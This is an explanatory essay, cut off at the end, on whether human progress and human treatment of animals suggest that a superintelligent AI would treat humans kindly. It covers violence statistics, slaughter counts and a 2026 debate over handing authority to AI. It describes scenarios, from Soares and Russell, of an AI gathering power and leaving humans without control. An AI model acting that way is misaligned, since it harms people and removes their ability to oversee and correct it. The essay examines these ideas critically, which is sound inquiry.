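# Does human treatment of animals show that greater capability brings greater kindness?

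## What is the argument that more capable minds will be kinder?

Some people expect very capable AI systems to treat humans well because humans became less cruel as they became more capable. Critics point to factory farming, the practice of keeping animals at high density, usually indoors, to produce meat, eggs or milk as cheaply as possible. Humans abolished legal slavery, but they also built factory farms, using the same science and wealth that the optimists credit for the improvement. The two sides disagree partly about the history and partly about how much people can infer from it about a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task.

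Capability here means the ability to achieve one's goals, whether through intelligence, knowledge, wealth or technology. Kindness means giving weight to the interests of weaker beings for their own sake, and the test is how people treat them. A farmer who feeds hens well only because healthy hens lay more eggs isn't being kind in this sense, even if the hens benefit.

### The argument in five steps

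Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans grew more capable.
2. Humans grew kinder.
3. The growth in capability caused the growth in kindness.
4. The same cause would work in an AI.
5. Humans would be among the beings that the AI treats well.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 2 is a claim about the historical record, and its truth depends a good deal on whose treatment one counts. Step 3 adds a cause, but many other things changed over the same centuries, including the growth of stronger states, the spread of trade and the move to cities. Step 4 applies that cause to machines, which conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Step 5 could fail even if the earlier steps held, since an AI might be generous only to other AIs.

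If step 1 is certain and each of the other four has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. So even when each step is likely, the historical argument by itself can give only limited reassurance. The remaining 59% isn't the chance that AI will be unkind, because an AI could turn out kind for some other reason, for instance because its makers managed to train it to be.

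The macroeconomist Scott Sumner made a version of the argument in the summer of 2025 at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers. He was in conversation with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI. The blogger Peter McCluskey (2025) reports in his reply, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, that Sumner sees agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this will continue once AIs are smarter than humans. McCluskey guesses that the evidence for this view is mainly the trend among humans.

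Nazi Germany is the obvious problem for this view, since Germany in 1933 was among the most scientifically advanced countries in the world. Sumner and the podcaster Liron Shapira discussed it as a possible historical outlier in Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites another reply, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few of the century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Dung thinks it reasonable to expect smarter people to be better at moral reasoning, as at other kinds of reasoning, other things being equal, but denies that a superintelligence would therefore have to be moral. Aaronson's observation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the regime drove out Jewish scientists, who needed no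 special moral insight to oppose it, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were early and vocal supporters.

Others reach Sumner's conclusion from different evidence. Alan D. Thompson, an AI adviser who once chaired Mensa's international committee for gifted families, draws on gifted humans in *Solace* (Thompson, 2025), which holds that high intelligence generally goes with deep ethics. A newsletter article, *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI*, cites a study of 52 AI models in which the larger ones came closer to human moral judgments. Agreement with human judgments is an odd measure to use for the present question, because humans farm animals by the billion.

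The idea also seems to come naturally to people who have no theory behind it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, using methods fixed in advance, and found that people infer a machine's moral competence and motivation from its intelligence. They call this inference an apparent misconception. The argument's intuitive appeal therefore shouldn't count for much as evidence, since people find it appealing whether or not its steps are sound.

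In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had already distinguished the quality of a superintelligence's moral thinking from its motivations, which the inference conflates. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to choose its original motivations.

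### Cooperating with one another, and including humans

McCluskey splits Sumner's claim in two. The first part is that entities who cooperate will dominate the world, partly because they use an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. The second is that those entities will cooperate with humans. McCluskey gives the first part a probability above 90% and worries almost entirely about the second.

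The first claim appeals to economists because agents who can trust one another trade more, fight less and end up with more, so over time they tend to outgrow agents who can't. McCluskey adds that the pattern goes back to the single cells whose cooperation produced multicellular life. This example supports the first claim but not the second, since a wolf's cells cooperate with one another and the wolf still eats deer.

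The second claim concerns what philosophers call the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests matter to a person or society. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, popularized the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He describes concern for others as beginning with kin and the local group, then widening to the nation and all humanity, and argues that there is no good reason for it to stop before it includes animals. Step 5 is the prediction that the AI's moral circle will include humans.

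McCluskey accepts that the moral circle has widened in the direction people today think it should, but asks how anyone could tell whether this is progress or fashion. Life expectancy and national income are fairly objective measures, and they suit the first claim well. For the moral circle, the only available measure is the moral standards people hold now. A society that judges its ancestors by its own opinions will find that history has moved towards those opinions, even if they are a fad.

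A second doubt is about why people widened their moral circle. It seems to McCluskey that they did so mostly because of pragmatic judgments about what they would gain or lose, and only modestly out of principled altruism. If so, whether an AI keeps humans inside its own circle depends on things that are hard to predict, such as how burdensome it is for the AI to deal with humans and whether it happens to have altruistic goals that cover them.

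Being inside the circle may not be entirely pleasant either. McCluskey points out that children have become less free to wander within living memory as adults have taken more care to keep them safe, much as keepers do with zoo animals. McCluskey finds it easy to imagine an AI looking after humans in the same way.

### The opposite inference

Other writers look at the same species and draw the reverse conclusion. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari advises anyone who wonders how super-intelligent cyborgs would treat ordinary humans to look at how humans treat animals. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine", in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. The blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) quotes a more mischievous remark from his book *Homo Deus*, that people have begun to care about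 lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one". If that were the real reason, step 4 would be weaker, because an AI with no prospect of becoming a lower life form itself would lack the motive.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, makes a related comparison, which he calls the gorilla problem, according to Shortform's summary of his book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas are intelligent, social animals, but they have almost no influence over their future because humans are more intelligent and decide what happens to the forests. The glossary publisher Envisioning explains the analogy as a warning that humans could become equally powerless beside a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human welfare.

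Soares, Sumner's opponent at LessOnline, also makes the comparison. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an October 2026 article from the animal-rights campaign Rise for Animals, quotes him on an AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal." In his scenario, the AI gathers power and uses up what humans need to live, but bears them no ill will. As an example, one of the news anchors interviewing Soares said that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison, even though she doesn't hate ants.

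Harari and Soares discuss treatment, while Russell's gorilla problem also concerns control. Humans could fund gorilla conservation well enough for every gorilla to live out its life in peace, but the gorillas would still have no say in the matter. Similarly, a kind AI would remove the danger that Soares describes, but humans would still have no control over their own future.

Both inferences generalise from one species. Nobody can check whether capability brought kindness on other planets, and human societies are poor substitutes for independent cases, since they share a biology and have copied one another's laws, religions and farming methods for thousands of years. Other animals don't provide more cases, because none has come close to the human degree of control over other species.

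The two sides also draw on different facts about their single case. Sumner argues from improvement over time in how people treat others, while Harari and Russell argue from how the stronger party treats the weaker one now. Both could be right, since kindness might be rising slowly from a very low starting point. Pigs may be treated better in two hundred years, but that doesn't help a pig in a factory farm today. Humans would likewise depend on how kind an AI was at the start and how long it took to become kinder.

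### What "capable" and "kind" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using these two words in more than one sense. Capability can mean intelligence, or it can mean knowledge, wealth and power. People in 2026 aren't obviously born with better brains than people in 1700. Scores on intelligence tests rose over the twentieth century, though psychologists dispute how much of that was a rise in intelligence itself. But people's knowledge and wealth have grown enormously, and so has what their machines and institutions let them do to the world and to other creatures. With AI, forecasters expect intelligence to grow first, and knowledge, wealth and power to follow from it. Step 4 can therefore fail if human kindness came from wealth and the AI's advantage is in intelligence.

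From how humans deal with cats and chickens, McCluskey has the impression that greater intelligence doesn't make people behave more ethically towards them, while greater wealth weakly tends to. People mostly know the ethical objections to the way they farm chickens, and cost seems to influence them more than any new insight. McCluskey gives no data for this.

Kindness has at least four measures: the attitudes people express, the treatment each being gets, the total harm done, and the share of their resources that people spend on weaker beings' welfare. One can improve while another gets worse. Imagine a town that keeps 1,000 hens in 1900 and 50,000 in 2000. Over the century, its yearly income grows from $100,000 to $1,000,000, and its yearly spending on the hens' welfare grows from $100 to $300. All the numbers are invented, including those on the harm scale, which runs from 0 (no harm) to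 10 (the worst harm).

| Measure | 1900 | 2000 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitudes: townspeople who think hens' suffering matters | 10% | 80% | Better |
| Treatment: yearly harm to each hen | 8 | 4 | Better |
| Total harm: hens × harm to each | 8,000 | 200,000 | 25 times worse |
| Share of income spent on hens' welfare | 0.1% | 0.03% | Worse |

An optimist can accurately cite the first two rows, and a critic the last two. Which row matters depends on the question. Someone asking whether humans have been good for hens should look at total harm. Someone asking what life would be like under a superintelligence will probably care most about how each being is treated, and should give little weight to attitudes, since an AI could easily express admirable ones.

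### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued publicly about whether superintelligent AI should ever have decision-making power over human affairs. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of the idea point to self-driving cars and say people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

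Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his view that humans will become "like pet Labradors", which is roughly the gorilla problem, except that the more capable party is kind. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents". The dominion in Genesis is over the fish, the birds and the cattle, so Moore was defending humans by appealing to their power over animals, the relationship that worries Harari.

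Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will to AI. He distinguished an AI that governs people from one that carries out a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The argument continued on 5 December, when Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cited an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is rough at best, because it comes from the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who had been living in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay on the subject.

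Supporters of handover needn't believe that capability brings kindness. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction only after people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals and behaviour matched what humanity wants. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish this. The five-step argument matters here because a person who believes it has less reason to insist on checking alignment first.

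The argument also matters for the other camp. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If Sumner is right, such limits would restrict the AI's kindness as well as its power.

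## Have people become less cruel to one another?

The second step of the argument, that humans grew kinder, is easiest to check against how people treat one another, because clerks have recorded some kinds of violence for centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the best-known case for it in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argues that violence has declined over long periods, at every scale from the family to the great powers, and that people may now be living in the most peaceful era in our species' existence.

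In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker says he counts physical violence against sentient beings, whether individuals or institutions commit it. He includes homicide, rape, war, genocide, executions and deliberate famines, but not inequality, pollution or insults. He measures violence relative to population size rather than as a total. He argues that if only totals mattered, halving the population without changing the murder rate would be a bigger improvement than cutting the murder rate by a third.

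The evidence gets weaker further back in time. For people who lived without a state, the book relies on wounds in excavated skeletons and on anthropologists' counts of deaths in tribal societies. It estimates that about 15% of them died violently, five times the share of people who died from war, genocide and man-made famine combined in the twentieth century. In 2013 the anthropologist Brian Ferguson reviewed the list of excavations and objected that it was a selection of unusually violent sites. Nobody has a random sample of prehistoric graves, so the 15% estimate is weak evidence of how common violent death was.

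### Homicide since the thirteenth century

Killings are recorded more reliably than beatings or rapes because, in Pinker's words, "a dead body is hard to explain away". His figures for Europe come mainly from the criminologist Manuel Eisner. Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) draws on more than ninety publications in several languages for about 390 local estimates of homicide rates in the centuries before national statistics.

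A typical estimate works like this. In 1278, royal judges visiting London listed 145 killings since their last visit, 25 years earlier. (Two of them followed a quarrel over a game of chess.) That makes about six a year, and if London had 40,000 inhabitants, the rate was about 15 per 100,000 people a year. Other estimates come from coroners' inquests, court records, or lists of people whom a town had banished for killing someone. Eisner's averages for western Europe are these:

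| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year | Number of estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | mostly national series |
| 20th century | 1.4 | national series |

Homicide rates fell at different times in different places. England's average dropped from 23 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to 7 by the sixteenth. Sweden's rates stayed very high until about 1620, then fell steeply, reaching 1.3 by 1754. In Italy, the district of Palermo still had a rate of 45 in the early 1880s, when Milan's was 3.6. Most European countries reached their lowest known rates around 1950, and rates then rose again. England's went from 0.7 in 1950–74 to 1.2 in 1975–94. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* (2026) uses death certificates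 to extend a later version of Eisner's series to 2023. Its early points look more precise than they are, since a single dot at 1250 represents the whole thirteenth century.

Worldwide homicide records begin much later. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates regional and global rates from national counts that governments submit, according to its *Intentional Homicide* (2026). Professional Security, a trade magazine, reports from the office's 2023 study that the world rate fell from 6.9 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 5.8 in 2021. The newest figures, in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026), show the rate falling 14%, from 5.9 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024.

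Homicide rates vary greatly by region. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia has a rate of 0.9 per 100,000 people, while Latin America and the Caribbean has a rate of 19.3, close to Eisner's estimate for sixteenth-century Europe. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* reports that the female homicide rate fell only half as fast as the male rate. Partners or relatives committed almost 60% of the intentional killings of women in 2024.

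### How good are the medieval numbers?

Some errors in the old records make the decline in homicide look too small. Medieval courts caught few killers, and in Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten brought a suspect to trial, so rates based on trials can be far too low.

Medical advances, by contrast, make the decline in violence look larger than it was, because people now survive wounds that would once have killed them. Eisner cites evidence that in mid-nineteenth-century New York about half of all homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern hospitals would save most of those. Even if we halve the medieval rate of 32 to allow for this, the result is 16, still more than eleven times the twentieth-century average. Pinker says that doctors before the late nineteenth century killed as many patients as they saved. Most of the decline in Eisner's table had already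 happened by then, so medicine can't explain that part.

The more damaging problems are in how historians chose and scaled their numbers. Carl Hammer's famous estimate for Oxford in the 1340s is 110 homicides per 100,000 people a year. Hammer had six years of coroners' rolls but dropped the first and last, which had fewer killings, because he assumed they were incomplete. Oxford had about 6,000 inhabitants, so a rate of 110 means six or seven killings a year. For fourteenth-century Nuremberg, Martin Schüssler left out the years without recorded killings and got rates between 20 and 65. Including the years in which the city recorded other crimes but no homicides lowers the average to 7.5.

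Population figures are no more reliable. An older study estimated that Hertfordshire had at most 12,000 inhabitants in the late sixteenth century, but later demographic work puts the number at about 58,000. Using the newer figures lowers the county's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6. England also has almost no usable records between about 1350 and 1559, when its homicide rate is supposed to have fallen most. Peter Schuster, whose counts for fifteenth-century Constance are in Eisner's database, had argued at length against calculating homicide rates from medieval records at all. Eisner used the counts anyway because Schuster had made clear where they came from.

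Eisner replies that he is trying to detect a change of ten to fifty times, not one of 50 or 60%, and that hundreds of independent estimates are unlikely to agree by accident. That would be a good answer if the errors were random. But a researcher who expects the Middle Ages to be violent will tend to treat low counts as gaps in the records and high counts as accurate, as Hammer and Schüssler did. Averaging more such estimates doesn't remove the bias.

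The evidence for a decline in homicide after about 1600 is much stronger, because a few places kept continuous records. In Kent the rate fell about tenfold between 1560 and 1985, from between three and six per 100,000 to between 0.3 and 0.7. Rates also fell clearly in Amsterdam and Stockholm in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It therefore seems safe to believe that homicide fell greatly over four hundred years, at least in north-western Europe, but how violent the Middle Ages were is much less certain.

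### Torture, slavery and the beating of children

Until the eighteenth century, courts in most of continental Europe could order torture to get a confession. Frederick the Great restricted the practice in Prussia in 1740 and ended it in 1754. Sweden followed in 1772, Austria in 1776 and France in the 1780s. More than 170 states have since joined the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, though police in many of them still torture suspects.

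*The Narrowing Circle*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes torture in parts of northern Europe as rare under the local peoples, common under Rome, rare again afterwards, and common once more when centralising states revived Roman law. Judges in 1750 therefore used a method that judges in 1100 had mostly done without, although the states of 1750 were far richer and better organised.

Slavery remained legal in some countries until the late twentieth century. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and began freeing the slaves in most of its colonies in 1834. France abolished slavery in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802, and abolished it for good in 1848. The United States abolished it in 1865, Brazil in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. No country's law now allows one person to own another, but the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million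 people were in forced labour in 2021.

Critics of Pinker bring up human trafficking and the American torture of terrorism suspects after 2001. Pinker replies that a secret practice that almost everyone condemns is enormously different from one that is legal, open and approved of by everyone. That seems right for slavery. A person in forced labour today can at least appeal to the law if they reach a police station, whereas in 1850s Georgia the police would have returned a runaway slave to the owner.

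The law on hitting children has changed much more than people's behaviour. In 1979, Sweden became the first country to ban all hitting of children, including by their parents, and nearly 70 countries had such a ban by 2025. Yet WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) estimates that adults physically punish 1.2 billion children at home each year, about half the world's children. In some countries, almost all pupils report that school staff have hit them. The spread of bans is therefore better evidence of what legislators think than of how children are treated.

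### War

The newest figures on war, however, show an increase. According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026), states took part in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since the program's records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each, the most such conflicts since 1992.

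Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, the second-highest annual toll since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 of them. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times the number in 2024, largely because of the massacres that followed the fall of the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Violence between non-state groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500, the lowest number since 2013.

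Even these numbers are uncertain. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, working from the same data, gives 245,000 deaths, up from 188,000 in 2024, while *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000. The UN's separate count of documented civilian deaths fell by 23% in 2025, to 37,163. That comparison is shaky because, as the UN Statistics Division explains, part of the high 2024 figure came from Syrian records that became accessible only after the regime fell, and many of those deaths probably happened in earlier years.

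Pinker measures violence by deaths relative to population, and by that measure 2025 was still far from the worst of the twentieth century. Conflicts killed about 245,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people, or three per 100,000, which is lower than the homicide rate. The Second World War killed about 55 million people in six years, or nearly 400 per 100,000 a year. Researchers disagree about whether the long period since then without a war on that scale is a trend or luck.

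Most wars are small, and a handful of huge ones account for most deaths. In 2016 the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb analysed the wars of the past two thousand years and found no sign that the timing of a very large war depends on how long ago the last one was. They also estimated that the expected death toll of a war is at least three times the recorded average, because any finite record is likely to lack the worst wars that could have happened.

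A peace as long as the present one would be unremarkable even if people were as warlike as before. Suppose that wars killing at least ten million people start at random, at a constant average rate of one a century. The chance of seeing none for 80 years is then e^(−0.8), or about 45%. The gap would have to last about 300 years before its probability fell to 5%, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, fitted more careful models to the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and concluded in 2018 that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

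The political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked at smaller conflicts as well, which are frequent enough to provide more data. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he separated how often states start using force against one another from how deadly wars become once they have begun. He found no general decline in either, though states started using force less often after the Cold War. Even that drop may not last, given the jump from two interstate conflicts to eight.

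Pinker says he isn't predicting that large wars will never happen again, only observing that they haven't happened recently, "a phenomenon which needs to be explained". The statisticians dispute that it needs explaining. If chance alone would produce such a gap nearly half the time, there may be nothing to explain. But they haven't shown that the danger is unchanged, only that the record of large wars is too short to show whether it has changed.

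Nuclear weapons make this uncertainty more serious because they increase the number of people one failure could kill. Pinker infers from their long non-use that the danger is probably very small. But by the same kind of calculation, 81 years without a nuclear attack are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about 3.7% a year. At that rate, an attack would be more likely than not within two decades.

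The death tolls for the earlier centuries used as a comparison are also disputed. *Better Angels* ranks history's worst atrocities by scaling each death toll to the world population of the mid-twentieth century, which puts the Second World War ninth. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China comes first, with 36 million deaths before scaling. That number is the difference between tax censuses taken before and after the rebellion. The fighting had wrecked the administration that did the counting, so many of the missing people had probably dropped off the registers rather than died.

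Elizabeth Kolbert objected in *The New Yorker* that the ranking compares the six-year Second World War with the Arab slave trade, which ranks third but lasted more than a thousand years. Pinker answered that the amount of violence matters more than its speed. But on the same page he also proposes asking how likely a person living in a given era was to become a victim. By that test, Kolbert has a point. On the book's scaled figures, the slave trade killed about 0.1 million people a year and the Second World War about nine million, so a random person in 1942 was in roughly 80 times as much danger as one living during the slave trade.

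Kolbert also complained that the book neglects colonial violence. This complaint was less fair because the same ranking, as Pinker points out, includes the destruction of the American Indians, the Atlantic slave trade and the Congo Free State.

### The narrowing circle

All this takes for granted that people know which changes are improvements. Gwern argues that the story of an expanding moral circle assumes its own conclusion, because historians call it progress when people start to care about a group but don't count the groups people stop caring about, saying that their members don't exist or never mattered. Gwern's examples of excluded groups include gods and spirits, the dead, fetuses, prisoners and perhaps future generations.

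Ancient Greeks fed their gods, housed them and consulted them on affairs of state, and almost nobody does now. This is the easiest case to dismiss, because the gods don't exist and so weren't harmed by the change. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* argues more generally that people can extend concern too far, to things with no welfare or interests, so narrowing that concern is sometimes an improvement.

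An optimist who discounts the loss of belief in gods as a correction of fact should discount much of the end of witch-hunting for the same reason. Europeans executed between 60,000 and 100,000 people for witchcraft, on Pinker's figures, and stopped largely because they ceased to believe in witches. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in the house isn't being humane. Ending the executions saved a great many innocent people, but it doesn't show that anyone had become kinder to those they thought guilty.

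Prisoners are a better test because they certainly exist. Gwern asks whether locking people up is better than the measured floggings of the past. He cites at least 50,000 American men in solitary confinement on any given day and a Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. Pinker replies that modern imprisonment, however unjust, can't compare with the lethal sadism of earlier punishments.

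World prison figures give some support to each view. The UN Statistics Division counted 11.6 million prisoners in 2024, or 145 per 100,000 people, slightly down from 150 in 2015. Nearly a third of them have not been sentenced, and prisons in 65% of countries are over capacity. Despite their wealth, Europe and Northern America imprison 273 people per 100,000, against 82 in sub-Saharan Africa. The United States, one of the richest countries, multiplied its imprisonment rate about fivefold between the early 1970s and 2008, so wealth plainly doesn't guarantee mildness towards prisoners. But Gwern's argument requires prisoners to have lost a standing they once had, and a convict in 1700, whom the state could brand, mutilate or hang for theft, had very little to lose. The change over three centuries looks more like an unfinished improvement than a narrowing of moral concern.

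By contrast, people now do less to honour the wishes of the dead. In 1379 William of Wykeham, the bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its members would pray for his soul for ever. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered that only these posts be kept if money ran short. The college now has one chaplain, no clerks and two prayers a year for its founder. English courts also refuse to enforce many arrangements meant to last for ever.

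Part of this is again a change of belief, since few of the fellows now think that prayers shorten anyone's time in purgatory. But Wykeham was a real person, and the college accepted his money on his terms. Philosophers still argue about whether breaking a promise to a dead man harms him. If it does, the dead are a group that people now treat worse than they once did, and they are completely at the mercy of the living. That would also fit Peter McCluskey's suspicion that people widen their moral circle mostly for practical reasons, since the dead can no longer reward or punish anyone.

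Gwern's objection therefore has some force against claims about the moral circle as a whole, but much less against the homicide figures. Londoners in 1278 didn't want to be stabbed any more than Londoners do today, and counting stabbings doesn't depend on whether the victims shared modern opinions.

### Which declines hold up, and what capability has to do with them

The fall in homicide in north-western Europe since about 1600 is well supported, and so is the worldwide abolition of legal slavery. Most legal systems no longer allow judicial torture, though some police still torture people. Homicide has probably fallen worldwide since 2000, but the fall is modest and the estimate depends on patchy national reporting. Researchers still dispute how high homicide rates were at their medieval peak, how violent prehistoric life was, and whether war has declined.

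None of this yet supports step 3, that growing capability caused the improvement, and the timing fits it poorly. England's homicide rate seems to have fallen most before the country had steam engines or mass schooling, and homicide rates across western Europe rose for several decades after 1950, while incomes and education were growing faster than ever. The geography of nineteenth-century homicide fits better, since killings were rarest in the industrial, literate north, but the north also had stronger states. Which of these factors, including those Pinker favours, caused the improvement is a separate question.

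Capability also made some cruelties possible. Without ocean-going ships, credit and insurance, Europeans could not have carried some 12.5 million enslaved Africans towards the Americas. Britain was among the largest carriers before it became the leading opponent of the slave trade, and it grew richer and more powerful throughout both periods.

Power may sometimes make people more lenient without making them kinder. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, although Americans have kept spying for foreign governments. Gwern suggests that this is because no traitor could now harm the country as badly as Benedict Arnold nearly did when he offered the British the fort at West Point. Gwern also suspects that the leniency would end if the country were ever in real danger.

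## What happened to animals over the same period?

Records of how people treat animals don't go back nearly as far as the homicide records. The best series, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), starts in 1961 and gives the number of animals slaughtered in each country. Since then the yearly number of land animals that people kill for food has grown about elevenfold.

The table below combines slaughter totals from several sources, all based on UN data. According to Compassion in World Farming's *Nine Food Production Patterns*, the number of animals slaughtered grew almost tenfold between 1961 and 2018, to 77 billion, which implies about 8 billion in 1961. The 1975 total comes from Quillette's *Animal Liberation Later*, and the 2006 and 2016 totals come from *The global juggernaut of animal slaughter* (2018), a post on Terrastendo, a campaigner's blog. The newest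 total comes from *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, updates every year.

| Year | Land animals killed | World population | Animals per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1961 | about 8 billion | 3.1 billion | 2.6 |
| 1975 | about 15 billion | 4.1 billion | 3.7 |
| 2006 | 55 billion | 6.6 billion | 8.3 |
| 2016 | 74 billion | 7.6 billion | 9.8 |
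| 2024 | 87.9 billion | 8.2 billion | 10.7 |

Chickens made up 78.5 billion of the 2024 total, or 89%, according to Four Paws' *Global Meat Exhaustion Day* (2026). People killed about 236 chickens for every cow or buffalo. The other animals were 4.2 billion ducks, 1.5 billion pigs, 1.4 billion turkeys, geese and other birds, 1.3 billion sheep and goats, 673 million rabbits and rodents, 333 million cattle and buffalo, and a few million horses and camels.

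Population growth explains only part of the rise. There are 2.7 times as many people as in 1961, and they produce twice as much meat each. World output was 71 million tonnes in 1961, and FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts it at 374 million in 2024. The number of animals killed per tonne of meat also doubled, from about 113 to about 235, because much more of the meat now comes from small animals. With the 1961 mix of animals, producing today's output would kill about 42 billion animals a year instead of 88 billion.

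The growth may be slowing. Robeco's *Meat consumption crossroads*, an asset manager's newsletter, reports that the number of animals per person has stayed at roughly 10.5 since 2019, with increases continuing only in middle-income countries. But the total is still rising. It grew by 1.85% in 2024, about twice as fast as the human population.

### How reliable are the counts?

The FAO depends on what governments send it and fills the gaps with its own estimates, and some of the results are absurd. Its 2017 figures listed 304,000 living turkeys in Denmark but only 1,000 slaughtered, which would mean Danish turkeys live for about 300 years. For Indonesia, a much bigger producer, the figures implied that meat chickens live for 257 days, when they are actually slaughtered at about 35 days. Chinese local officials used to exaggerate pork production to improve their chances of promotion.

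Other errors make the totals too low. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* explains that the slaughter series leaves out animals that die of disease or accidents on the farm. It also leaves out the billions of male chicks that egg producers kill on their first day because they will never lay. For ducks, rabbits and other minor species, many countries report late or not at all. Faunalytics left ducks out until 2024, then found that people kill more of them than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

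None of this puts the trend in doubt, because an elevenfold increase is far too large to be a reporting error. As a rough check, dividing the world's poultry meat by the number of slaughtered birds gives about 1.8 kilograms each, which is believable for a plucked and gutted bird. The check isn't fully independent, since statisticians sometimes calculate one number from the other. The total for any one country in any one year is much less reliable.

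### Farmed fish and shrimps

The FAO reports farmed fish only by weight, so researchers have to estimate the number of animals. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, divided each country's tonnage of each species by the weight of one fish at slaughter. A tonne of 5-kilogram salmon is 200 animals and a tonne of 20-gram fish is 50,000, so the total depends heavily on the smallest species. The researchers found 237 slaughter weights in 159 documents, ranging from government surveys to marketing websites. These gave direct estimates for 91 species, which make up 81% of the tonnage. For most of the rest, the researchers extrapolated from related fish.

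People killed an estimated 78 to 171 billion farmed fish in 2019. The midpoint, 124 billion, is nine times the number in 1990. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives an updated estimate of 86 to 180 billion for 2022.

Much of the uncertainty comes from one species, the pond loach, a small fish farmed almost entirely in China. Mood and colleagues estimate that farmers killed 14 to 36 billion of them. Becca Franks and colleagues, who inferred slaughter weights from the maximum size of each species, estimated only 2.5 to 4.1 billion for the year before. Fish weights also change over time. The weight of Scottish farmed salmon rose from 4.1 to 5.2 kilograms between 2002 and 2019, so applying the old weight to the new tonnage would overcount the fish by 28%. Mood and all three colleagues work for groups that campaign for fish or farm animals, but they published their weights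 and tested several ways of choosing among them, and the width of their range seems about right.

Even the top of that range omits most of the fish. It excludes those that die before harvest, which for farmed tilapia can be 30–50% in the last stage of rearing alone. It also excludes fish used as live feed. The mandarin fish, a Chinese delicacy, eats only live prey, and one system that the FAO describes supplies 4,500 newly hatched carp for each mandarin fish. If that is typical, this one delicacy uses about 3 trillion carp a year. Most farmed fish that reach harvest suffocate in air or die in icy water without being stunned first.

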